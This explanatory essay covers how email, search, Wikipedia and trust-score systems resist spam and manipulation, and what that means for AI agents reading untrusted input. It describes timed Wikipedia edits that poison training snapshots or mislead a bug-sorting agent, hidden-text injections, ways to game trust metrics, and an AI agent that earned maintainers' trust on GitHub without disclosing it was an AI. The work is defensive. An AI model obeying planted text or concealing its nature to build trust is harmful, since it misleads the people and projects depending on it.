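Quick repair protects readers because few of them arrive while a page is damaged. Suppose that vandals damage an article once every 100 days and that each incident lasts five minutes. The share of time for which the article is damaged is

5 / (100 × 24 × 60) = 5 / 144,000 ≈ 0.000035,

so a reader who arrives at a random moment has about 3.5 chances in 100,000 of seeing the damage.

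The average for Wikipedia in 2002–2006 was about 100 times higher. Vandals hit some popular pages far more often. A few long incidents also add more to the average duration than many short ones. If one incident in 100 lasts 35 hours, as the blank "Message" page did, and the other 99 last five minutes, the average rises to 26 minutes and the risk to 18 in 100,000.

The sum also assumes that when a reader arrives has nothing to do with when the edit is made. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker can time an edit so that this assumption fails. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of all its articles, which AI developers use as training data. The snapshot process copied articles in order of their ID numbers, so an attacker could predict roughly when it would reach a given page and edit the page just beforehand. The edit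 would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverted it on the live page minutes later.

An attacker's edit needs to survive for only a few minutes, and vandalism on English Wikipedia took an average of 2.5 hours to detect. The anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG would remove a blatant edit sooner, but it misses more than half of all vandalism, and an attacker can make the edit subtle.

Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the problem and proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep the edit in place for the whole snapshot. Or it could hold each copy for longer than vandalism usually lasts, and apply trusted editors' corrections from that period before releasing it. Neither would fully solve the problem, because an attacker can pick pages or languages with few reviewers.

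An attacker can also time an edit for an agent that runs on a schedule or starts in response to a stranger's action. Suppose someone adds a false claim to a Wikipedia article about a file format and immediately files a bug report that cites the article. If the bug-sorting agent opens the article within the next five minutes, its chance of reading the false version is close to 100%, not 3.5 in 100,000. Ross reports a related problem with chatbots, which pick up new Wikipedia edits so quickly that even obscure articles have become targets.

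Wikipedia's defences work best when bad text is easier to remove than to write, which is true of swear words but much less true of AI-written articles with plausible references. They also need enough people watching each page and a full history from which to restore it. Even then, some readers will see the damage before anyone repairs it. This does little harm if they recognise an obscenity as vandalism and come back later, but an agent may already have closed a bug report because of what it read, and reverting the article won't reopen the report.

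## How did email and web search learn to live with spam?

Anyone can send an email or publish a web page, so both systems attract *spam*, which is unwanted bulk email or pages built to trick a search engine. In mid-2004 about 65% of email was spam, and the average user received about 80 spam messages a day and 45 real ones. Email providers and search engines try to filter out spam before users see it, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers mostly remove bad text after it appears. The providers and search engines also judge the source as well as the text.

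### Filters that count words

A *naive Bayes* filter compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), give the rule. For a message with words w₁ to wₙ, the odds that it is spam are

P(spam) / P(legit) × P(w₁ | spam) / P(w₁ | legit) × … × P(wₙ | spam) / P(wₙ | legit).

The method is naive because it treats words as independent, as if seeing "New" made "York" no more likely. Suppose half of all email is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1, and the filter blocks a message when those odds reach 10 to 1. To keep the calculation short, this example leaves out the words a message lacks, which a full filter also counts.

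| Word in the message | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate email with it | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 10% | 0.5% | 20 to 1 |
| discount | 10% | 2% | 100 to 1 |
| meeting | 2% | 8% | 25 to 1 |
| Thursday | 1% | 5% | 5 to 1 |

With only the first two words, the message scores far above the spam threshold. Adding "meeting" and "Thursday" gets it past the filter, and the recipient still sees an advertisement for pills.

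Lowd and Meek called this a *good word attack* and measured how many words it takes. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a *maximum entropy* filter on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters give each word a weight, but they calculate the weights differently. Adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, because spammers already padded their messages with them. Words that were common in news stories or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. A spammer with an account behind the filter could do better still by sending test messages to see which ones got through.

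| What the spammer does | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text | 112 | 149 |
| Sends 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Sends 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Each figure is the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than the other filter, but it was easier to fool once the spammer could test it, because it gave some words very large weights.

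Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. In their experiments, the attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After training on examples of the attack, the filters blocked about as much as before. The experiments didn't test whether spammers could then adapt to the retrained filters. Retraining also depends on spammers using the same good words in many messages, since the filter learns from the early ones to block the later ones.

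### Which domain sent it?

A provider can also check whether the sending machine has sent spam before, whatever the message says. Many providers consult shared *blocklists* of internet addresses that have sent spam. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) compared one such list with the machines of Storm, a *botnet*, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Of the 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half.

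Blocklists were also one reason botnets existed. Once providers blocked spammers' own machines, spammers took over other people's, whose IP addresses had no bad record. A reputation is only useful if it belongs to an identity that its owner wants to keep and that others can't use. Email addresses were unsuitable for tracking reputation at first, because a sender could type any address into the "From" line.

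Three checks now make it much harder to fake an email from someone else's domain, such as a bank's. An email has two sender addresses. The reader sees the "From" address but usually doesn't see the return address, which is used for delivery failures.

With *SPF* (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the machines that may send its email. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on it. Honest email often fails this check when someone forwards it, because the forwarding machine isn't on the list.

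With *DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the body and some of the headers with a private key, and names the signing domain. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's public records and checks the signature. A valid signature means that someone with the domain's key signed the message and nobody has changed the signed parts since.

A spammer could pass both SPF and DKIM by using their own domain for the return address and the signature, while putting the bank's name in the "From" line. *DMARC* (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes this gap by having the receiving server check whether the domain in the "From" line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. If neither matches, the server looks up whether the domain's owner wants it to deliver the message anyway, treat it as suspicious or reject it. The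 owner can also ask for reports on who has been using the domain. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, issued a new version in May 2026, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026). The new version still leaves the final decision on each message to the receiver.

A message that passes all three checks can still be a fraud. A spammer can register a new domain with a name much like the bank's, publish the right records and sign every message. But the checks link each message to a domain that can acquire a reputation, so a provider can distrust the new domain because it has no history, or because its earlier messages drew complaints.

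The checks also don't show who wrote a message. When a stranger comments on a bug report, GitHub emails the comment to the maintainers. That email passes the checks because GitHub did send it, so an agent that trusts email from GitHub will trust what the stranger wrote.

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders. Google applies its rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders need SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing email. They must also keep their rate of spam complaints below 0.3%, which is the requirement that reflects whether people want the email. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. This is a large change in senders' behaviour, but it doesn't measure spam, because spammers can authenticate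 their messages too.

### Making senders pay

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so many people have proposed charging for it. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested requiring computing time instead of money. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle for each message, and the receiver could check the answer quickly. A few seconds per message would hardly matter to most people but would slow a spammer down a great deal. The best-known version of this *proof of work*, Adam Back's hashcash, ties each puzzle to one recipient and a time, so a spammer can't reuse the answer.

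In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer could run a computer for about a dollar a day. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and if the price returned to that level, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to about 2,000 messages a day, which means 43 seconds of work per message.

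Spammers also use other people's computers, for which they pay nothing. Laurie and Clayton assumed that they controlled a million, and asked how to get spam down to 1% of the volume of legitimate email. Each machine could then send only 250 messages a day, so the puzzle would have to take

86,400 seconds / 250 ≈ 346 seconds.

The average honest computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so the limit was only about four times normal use. Among some 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than four times the average in a day. Many people also switch on their computer shortly before they write, and with an hourly limit the puzzle would have hindered about 13% of customers.

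The replies mostly proposed requiring proof of work from fewer people. Back pointed to a scheme that required it only for a first message to someone new. In *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) answered that the paper had tested pure proof of work, and that such schemes might change the calculations but brought "lots of complications". By then, Back was using hashcash only as a sign that a message was probably legitimate, so that a filter would make fewer mistakes. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed setting the puzzle only for messages that a filter already suspected. That spares most honest senders, but it relies on the filter again, and a spammer who has found the right good words to get past it would never receive a puzzle.

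Laurie and Clayton's objection still seems right when every sender faces the same charge. They wanted a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest senders need to send and what spammers can afford to send, but found a factor of four to eight.

### Why spam needs volume

To find out how much spam earns, Kanich and colleagues took over a small part of Storm. They changed the links in messages that its machines were already sending, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' site. Over 26 days the machines sent about 347 million advertisements for an online pharmacy, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.5 million messages. With so few buyers, chance alone could have made the count as low as 19 or as high as 40.

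Filters were one reason for the low rate. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000, and Hotmail none. Another reason was people's indifference. A different Storm campaign sent fake greeting cards that tried to infect the reader's computer. These cost the victim no money up front, yet only one message in 265,000 succeeded, according to *Spamalytics*, a summary by CCIED, the research centre behind the study. The summary also warns against applying these rates to other campaigns.

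The 28 purchases would have brought in about $2,732, or roughly $8 per million messages. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million at the time, so the campaign would have lost money at that price. Storm's operators were probably sending the advertisements themselves, at much lower cost. With margins this thin, a defence that halves the response rate may make a campaign unprofitable, even if some messages still get through.

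In general an attempt is worth making if

p × V > c,

where p is the probability of success, V is what a success is worth and c is the cost of the attempt. For pharmacy spam V was about $100 and p was tiny, so spammers needed an extremely low c and hundreds of millions of attempts. Now suppose that a success is worth $100,000 because it yields the key to a company's cloud account or the token for publishing popular software. Even at one success in 12.5 million, a million messages would bring in $8,000 on average, a hundred times the price of sending them. At a success rate of 1%, the attacker could spend almost $1,000 on each attempt and still come out ahead.

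That attacker doesn't need to send many messages. One carefully written bug report might be enough, and most spam defences would not stop it. The sender isn't on a blocklist yet, a filter has no earlier copies to learn from, and a rule for people who send 5,000 messages a day doesn't apply. Laurie and Clayton's hardest puzzle, at a dollar a day for the computer, would add 0.4 cents to the cost of sending the report.

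### Text that only the machine reads

Since the 1990s, search engines have dealt with text written for machines. A search engine ranks pages partly by their words, so site owners filled pages with popular search terms and hid those terms from human visitors, for instance with white text on a white background. Some sites go further and use *cloaking*, which means sending the search engine a different page from the one people get. Google's spam policies give the example of a site showing the search engine a page about travel and visitors a page about discount drugs.

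Google looks for both practices with automated systems and sometimes has a person review a site, which can lead to a penalty it calls a *manual action*. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, and so lose visitors. That matters to a site that hid text to attract visitors, but it wouldn't matter to someone who has planted text on a throwaway page for one agent to read.

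The rule against hidden text depends on a difference between what a person sees and what the machine receives. Classifiers for planted instructions are instead meant to assess whether the words look malicious. A search engine can check for this difference by displaying the page as a browser would, or by fetching it a second time while posing as an ordinary visitor. This check would have caught the hidden instructions in Trail of Bits' translation request, but not Tenet's fake error message, which was in plain view.

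Many legitimate pages also hide text. The text in some menus is hidden until someone clicks on them, and other text is there only for software that reads pages aloud to blind people. Google permits these uses but prohibits hiding text solely to manipulate search engines, so a person or program still has to judge why text is hidden.

People now use white-on-white text, an old search spam trick, to target AI systems. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, notes that it has turned up in a US court filing. Google's definition of spam includes attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers as well as its search rankings.

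### Links that carry no endorsement

Search engines also rank pages by who links to them, treating a link as a kind of recommendation. A link from a respected site counts for more. Spammers realised that they could create such links themselves by posting comments on other people's blogs. A comment with a link to a pizza restaurant could give the restaurant's page some of the blog's standing.

In 2005 the large search engines agreed on a label, *nofollow*, that a site can add to a link in its page's code. Readers can still click the link, but search engines give the page it leads to no credit for it in their rankings. Blog software can add the label to every link in the comments, and commenters can't remove it. Wikipedia adds it to links to outside sites. Google also requires nofollow or a similar label, *sponsored*, on paid links.

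Nofollow is unusual among these defences because nobody has to work out which comments are spam. The software treats all strangers' links alike, and the comments stay up for people to read. But honest recommendations from strangers lose their credit too. Google softened the rule in 2019 and now treats the label as a hint that it may disregard.

The label didn't end comment spam. It removed one reason to post, which was to raise a link's search ranking through the standing of the site it appeared on. But posting takes so little effort that a few readers clicking can still make it worthwhile, and some sites don't use the label.

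### Renting a good name

A page can also inherit standing from its domain. Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain. This is a sensible guess when the page has no record of its own, and it usually holds when one organisation writes the whole site. But it also lets a respected site rent out its standing. A medical site can let a marketing company publish a page about the best casinos, and the page will rank far better than it would on the company's own domain.

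Google named this practice *site reputation abuse* and introduced a policy against it in 2024. The policy covers third-party content published on a site mainly to exploit that site's ranking. Enforcement began in the United States that May and reached many European sites in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025).

To apply it, Google's reviewers have to consider who is responsible for a page, not just which domain it is on. They check whether the page matches the rest of the site in appearance and quality, whether it names an author or someone else who answers for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. In one of Google's examples, it would probably take no action against a news site's cooking section written by a freelancer, because the site names the author and takes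 editorial responsibility. In another, it would probably act against a business publication's unsigned article about CBD oil, which duplicates a marketplace's text and isn't linked from any of the site's menus.

Outsiders wrote both pages, but an editor checked the freelancer's page and approved it on the publication's behalf, whereas the publication only hosted the other one. A trusted domain is evidence about a page's reliability to the extent that the domain's owner has reviewed the page.

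Forums and comment sections are exempt because they exist to publish strangers' posts. A stranger's post on a respected forum may still benefit from the forum's reputation. An agent that trusts a list of approved domains has the same weakness, and it has no reviewer to ask who is responsible for the page.

European publishers complained that the policy cost them advertising income. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, as medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Regulators objected that the policy affected a common and legitimate way for publishers to make money, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026).

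Google partly gave way. Since 30 August 2026, its manual actions under the policy have not affected what people see in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). There, Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits. Google still objects in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that an overbroad use of the law could keep it from dealing with real threats to its results. The Commission welcomed the change and will monitor it, according to InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026).

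Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, explains that a demotion pushes a page below the place it would otherwise have, while separation takes away the advantage it gets from its host site. The two may leave a casino page in much the same position. Separation seems the better answer to pages that rely on a host's reputation, because it removes only that advantage, so a mistake harms an honest publisher less. Google had already described systems that treat a starkly different section as a standalone site in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024). The drawback of separation is speed, since Google gives no timetable and the page keeps its advantage until the separation takes effect.

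### What the defences relied on

A few companies handle so much email and search traffic that others have to follow their rules. Google and Yahoo could get bulk senders to authenticate their messages because being unable to reach Gmail users would seriously harm a business. The same power made a spam rule a matter for competition regulators. Agents have no equivalent gatekeeper, because each project connects its own tools, and an attacker can reach the bug-sorting agent through GitHub without dealing with anyone else.

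The large providers also learn from a huge number of mistakes. When Hotmail's users labelled messages as spam, they trained a filter that protected everyone else's mailbox, and spam that reached thousands of people soon produced thousands of labels. A project that receives 50 reports and comments a day gets far fewer examples, and its maintainers may never find out that a report or comment misled their agent.

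Most importantly, a spam filter's mistakes do little harm, whether it catches a real message or lets spam through. A real message that is caught usually goes to the spam folder, where the recipient can find it, so a provider can block suspicious email without being sure that it's spam. If spam gets through, the recipient can delete it in a second. Mistakes in search do more harm, because a site that Google penalises in error loses visitors until a reconsideration request succeeds. An agent's mistakes can be worse than either, because some of its actions are irreversible.

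## How are trust scores for strangers computed, and how are they gamed?

An agent whose actions are hard to undo needs to know how far to rely on a stranger before it acts. A *trust score* is a number or level that a system gives an author, source or piece of text to predict how reliable it is. Some scores grow with activity, such as the number of edits an account has made, so anyone with enough time can raise them. Others start with a few people or pages that the operator already trusts and spread through their endorsements, so a stranger needs an endorsement from a person or page that already has trust.

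### Scores from text that survives

*A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) proposed a score later known as WikiTrust. An author's score rises when later editors keep the author's text and falls when they undo the author's edits. Editors do not rate each other directly. An editor who wants to damage a rival's score has to revert the rival's work, and loses points if someone else restores it.

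Suppose an author adds n words to an article and a later editor with score R leaves m of them in place. With the constants that Adler and de Alfaro fitted to the Italian Wikipedia, the author gains

7.85 × (m / n) × n^0.6 × ln(1 + R).

Long contributions earn more than short ones, though less than in proportion to their length. The logarithm keeps editors with very high scores from outweighing everyone else. The rule applies to each of the next ten versions of the article, and a second rule covers deletions and rearrangements.

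A new account starts with a trust score of 0.1, and the maximum is 22,026. If a newcomer adds 100 words and the next editor keeps them all, the newcomer gains about 12 points when that editor is also new and about 1,240 when that editor has the maximum score.

Adler and de Alfaro tested the score's predictions by computing it at the moment of each edit and then checking what happened to the edit. On the French Wikipedia, other editors quickly undid 5.7% of edits by non-anonymous authors (measured in words). For authors in the lowest fifth of the scale, the figure was 23.9%, or 4.2 times the average. But about three-quarters of these authors' edits lasted longer, and they made only 32% of the edits that were quickly undone.

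A simple count of each author's past edits did almost as well, with 21.6% compared with 23.9%. Adler and de Alfaro thought the count would work less well if Wikipedia made it the official measure, because people would then write programs to make pointless edits. Their test used old edits, made when nobody was trying to raise their edit count.

WikiTrust is harder to farm, but under its published formula, described above, a vandal with two new accounts could still lift one of them out of the lowest fifth of the scale, which ends at about 6.4 points. The vandal would use that account to add 100 words to a page that nobody watches, then make a small change to the page from the other account. Later work on such scores tightened the rules so that coordinated accounts gain nothing extra.

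### Trust that spreads along links

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from the observation that good pages seldom link to spam. A person checks a small set of pages, called *seeds*, and a program spreads trust from the good ones along their links. The scores satisfy

t = αTt + (1 − α)d.

Here t is the list of all pages' trust scores, and T is a table of the links between pages. Its entry for pages p and q is 1/ω(q) if q links to p, and 0 otherwise, where ω(q) is the number of pages q links to. Each page thus divides its trust equally among the pages it links to. The list d holds the starting trust, which the good seeds share equally and which is 0 for every other page. The number α, usually 0.85, is the proportion of trust passed along links at each step. The program starts with t = d and recalculates the right-hand side about 20 times,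 until the scores settle.

Take a web of four pages. Page 1 is a university's site and the only seed. It links to page 2, a programming guide, which links to page 3, a forum. The forum links back to the guide and also, because a spammer has posted there, to page 4, a fake pharmacy. The equation becomes

t₁ = 0.15
t₂ = 0.85 × (t₁ + t₃/2)
t₃ = 0.85 × t₂
t₄ = 0.85 × t₃/2.

Putting the first and third lines into the second gives t₂ = 0.1275 + 0.361 × t₂, so t₂ ≈ 0.200. The forum then gets 0.170 and the pharmacy 0.072. The pharmacy's entire score comes from the spammer's one forum post. If the forum had put a nofollow label on the link, the pharmacy would have received nothing.

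Now suppose the spammer creates another page that exchanges links with the pharmacy. Trust that used to stop at the pharmacy now circulates between the two pages, and the pharmacy's score rises to 0.260, higher than any honest page's. But a thousand such pages would raise it no further, because they start with no trust and can return only what they receive from the pharmacy. The spammer's pages can't hold more than 0.481 in total, however many there are. On the real web their share would be far smaller, since a busy forum divides its trust among thousands of links.

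How much a spammer can gain by creating pages depends on which pages are seeds. In the simplest version of PageRank, the formula behind Google's original ranking, every page gets an equal share of d. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) pointed out that this lets a spammer gain rank simply by creating pages. Adding 996 pages to the example would give the spammer 997 of the 1,000 shares. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) proved that, with honest seeds, the spammer's total score is at most (1/(1 − α) − 1) times the score that the honest pages linking to the spammer had before the attack, or 5.7 times when α is 0.85.

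Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They used 178 seeds, all controlled by an identifiable organisation such as a university or a company. One of the researchers, who had learned from professional spam reviewers, then checked a sample of 748 sites by hand. Of the 20 groups into which each method's scores divided the sites, TrustRank's top five contained almost no spam, whereas nearly 20% of the sites in PageRank's second-highest group were spam.

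More than a third of the sites had no incoming links, so they received no trust. TrustRank can't distinguish a good site that nobody has linked to from a spam site. Spammers can also attract genuine links with what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a *honey pot*, a set of useful pages, such as copies of software documentation, that contain hidden links to spam. People link to the documentation, and TrustRank passes trust from their sites on to the spam.

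*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) applies nearly the same equation to people who exchange files with strangers. Each participant rates the others by how many good and bad files they have supplied, and these ratings take the place of links. In a simulation where 40% of participants were malicious and vouched for one another, about 10% of downloads were bad, compared with 87% without the scores.

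The attackers did better with spies, accounts that supplied only good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for accomplices. With spies, the attackers had to supply about 400 good files to spread 5,000 bad ones. When each account mixed good and bad files, they had to supply more than 1,000 good files to spread the same number of bad ones.

### Limiting the cost of a mistake

Levien launched Advogato, a website for free software developers, in November 1999. Its members certified one another as competent developers, and a program used the certificates to decide who could post. The program treated certificates as pipes through which trust flows from a seed, a method developed from a design in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998).

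The program gives each account a *capacity*, which shrinks with its distance from the seed. Ruderman lists Advogato's capacities as 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two certificates away and 50 for accounts three away. Each account that trust reaches uses one unit to join the community and can pass on the rest of its capacity to accounts it has certified. The program then finds the flow of trust that admits the most accounts.

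All the trust that reaches an attacker's accounts has to pass through honest members who have certified one of them by mistake. If C is the set of these members and c(x) is the capacity of member x, then

number of bad accounts admitted ≤ sum over all x in C of (c(x) − 1).

A member with a capacity of 50 can thus let in at most 49 bad accounts, even if the member certifies hundreds or the attacker uses them to certify a million more. Levien distinguished between tricking a member into issuing one certificate and taking over the member's account to issue any number. Because Advogato limits each member rather than each certificate, a takeover gains the attacker little more than a single mistaken certificate would.

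Ruderman found a flaw in this guarantee, which is that an attacker can increase the capacities it depends on. In the example, the attacker fools one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1 each. The formula seems to allow 399 bad accounts. But the attacker's account, now four steps closer to the seed than those distant members, can certify all of them. This raises their capacities to 25, and the limit becomes

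399 + 400 × 24 = 9,999.

The number of accounts that actually get in depends on how much trust reaches those members. In the comments on Ruderman's post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Matt Brubeck objected that attackers might only be able to get certificates for their own accounts. He withdrew the objection after Ruderman explained that the attack requires only those certificates.

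Advogato's members also made simpler mistakes. Someone impersonated Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, by registering as "rms", the initials by which programmers know him, and 288 members certified the account at the highest level. One of them suspected it was fake but certified it anyway, as a tribute to Stallman. Levien still reported very little spam or abuse on the site, but it had just over 1,000 active accounts at the time and may not have been worth attacking.

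### Agreement between people who usually disagree

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An early version of this system, now called Community Notes, recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Researchers soon noticed that a coordinated group could exploit this. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described a replacement that predicts each rating as

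r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

A rating r is 1 if user u finds note n helpful and 0 if not. μ reflects how generous raters are overall, and i(u) reflects how generous user u is. The program works out a viewpoint f(u) for each rater and f(n) for each note from past ratings alone, without asking about anyone's politics. When the rater and note lean the same way, the product f(u)f(n) is positive and accounts for some of the approval. What remains after these terms is i(n), the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint. The program publishes notes whose i(n) is at least about 0.40.

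Suppose that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally generous, and that they fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. A note gets 90 helpful ratings from one camp and 10 unhelpful ratings from the other. The equations are 0.3 + i(n) + f(n) = 1 and 0.3 + i(n) − f(n) = 0, so f(n) is 0.5 and i(n) is only 0.2. Despite 90% approval, the note stays unpublished. Another note, which 80% of each camp finds helpful, has an f(n) of 0 and an i(n) of 0.5, and appears under the post. (The real program also makes adjustments for notes with few ratings.)

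According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still requires this kind of agreement and places everyone on a single scale of viewpoints. People at opposite ends of that scale may share another interest, such as owning the same cryptocurrency, so their agreement would look more impartial than it is.

An attacker could also create fake raters for both camps. For a few weeks, half would copy one side's ratings and half the other side's, and then all of them would approve the same note. The formula can't prevent this, because ratings are its only information about people. In the pilot version, Community Notes asked contributors for a verified phone number from a trusted US carrier, which makes each fake rater more expensive. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes a different scoring method meant to resist manipulation better.

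### One person, many names

John Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the practice of creating many false identities to gain influence. Douceur argued that a system can't rule out such attacks under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities. If each new member has to solve a computing puzzle, an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 1,000 members. The system would also have to test everyone at the same moment, because otherwise the attacker could use one computer to pass the test for each identity in turn.

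Levien argued that a central identity service is unnecessary because a trust metric can limit the damage if it starts from a seed, a chosen set of trusted members. The seed is essential because any system that treats all its members alike is open to Sybil attacks, according to a proof Traupman cites. Ruderman gives the example of an attacker who creates a double of every member and copies all their certificates. The real and fake communities then look identical, and only the choice of whom to trust at the start can distinguish them.

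Free identities also harm honest newcomers, as Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed with game theory in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). The core of the problem fits in one line. If a new identity costs c, a person with a bad record has no reason to start again only if

value of the old identity ≥ value of a new identity − c.

When new names are free (c is zero), a system that treats newcomers better than known offenders gives offenders a reason to come back as newcomers. Honest newcomers therefore face distrust until they prove themselves, and Friedman and Resnick found that no other arrangement does much better under this condition. They considered charging for entry, which shuts out people who can't pay, and having an authority issue each person a single permanent pseudonym.

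WikiTrust follows this logic by starting everyone near zero, though Adler and de Alfaro regretted that this treats good newcomers like vandals. EigenTrust also starts newcomers at zero, but its users download from an unproven stranger 10% of the time so that honest newcomers can earn trust. That risk is reasonable for a file that the user can delete, but a bug-sorting agent that ran commands from 10% of new accounts would soon run a harmful one.

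### Bought stars

GitHub users can give a repository a *star* to bookmark it or show appreciation. Many programmers look at the number of stars when they choose software, and merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. It also searched for groups of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same repositories within the same 30 days, as a merchant's accounts must do to deliver on time.

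They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, and 18,617 repositories that had probably run a campaign to get them, using about 301,000 accounts. In July 2024, the worst month, one in six repositories that received at least 50 stars had run such a campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This suggests the method mostly finds real offenders, though He and colleagues warn that some of the suspects may be innocent. In a test on a malware campaign that other researchers had documented, the method found 81% of the repositories.

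Most of the deleted repositories had names that advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably traps containing malware. One that claimed to be a blockchain application stole cryptocurrency from people who ran it. At least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake.

Fake stars made repositories look popular, but only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in the records He and colleagues had of GitHub's trending list, and the stars attracted real attention for less than two months. An agent that compares two unfamiliar packages and picks the one with more stars may still be misled. A TrustRank-style count, which weights each star by how trusted the account behind it is, would give 100 stars from throwaway accounts almost no weight.

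### Patient infiltration and stolen accounts

The attack on xz, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, relied on a reputation earned through useful work. An account named Jia Tan began sending useful changes to the project in 2021. The project's main developer, Lasse Collin, maintained it unpaid and had little time. In 2022, other accounts with almost no history elsewhere complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including for publishing new versions.

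In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions and fast-updating editions of Linux. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the account.

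Every score in this section would have rated Jia Tan highly. Other developers kept the account's code, as WikiTrust requires, and the project's own maintainer, an obvious choice of seed, endorsed it. These scores are predictions that an author will keep behaving as before, but an infiltrator plans to change. Advogato would at least have limited how many accomplices Jia Tan could bring in, but a single author can plant a backdoor.

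A thief can skip the years of preparation by stealing an account that is already trusted. The trust score summarises the account's past and can't show that someone else is now using it. In September 2025 attackers used a fake security email to get the login details of the maintainer of chalk, debug and other npm packages. They then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The thief who used Cline's npm token similarly exploited the reputation of an established product.

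The table rates each design by what its rules allow.

| Design | Many fake accounts | Bought approval | Patient infiltration | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of stars or edits | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| WikiTrust | Some, because approval from new accounts counts for little | Some, if other editors watch the page | None until the damage starts | None until editors undo the damage |
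| TrustRank and EigenTrust | Strong, if the seeds are honest | Good, unless trusted members sell theirs | None | Limits the trust a thief can pass on |
| Advogato | Strong, apart from Ruderman's attack | Good, unless trusted members sell theirs | Limits accomplices, not the infiltrator | Limits accomplices, not the thief |
| Community Notes | Weak if the accounts can imitate both camps | Some, because the buyer needs both camps | Good against a single rater | Good, because one rater has little influence |

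### Reputations that AI can build

Hao He and colleagues found that accounts in fake-star campaigns on GitHub rarely opened issues, proposed code or wrote comments, which were much harder to fake than stars. Their data ended in 2024, and AI agents can now do all three at very little cost.

In February 2026, the security company Socket described an AI agent that used the name Kai Gritun. The agent had opened a GitHub account on 1 February and within about two weeks had proposed 103 changes to 95 repositories. Maintainers of 22 projects accepted some of its code. The account's profile didn't mention that it belonged to an AI. Socket did not report anything malicious in the code, but it compared the case with xz, where a similar record had taken years to build.

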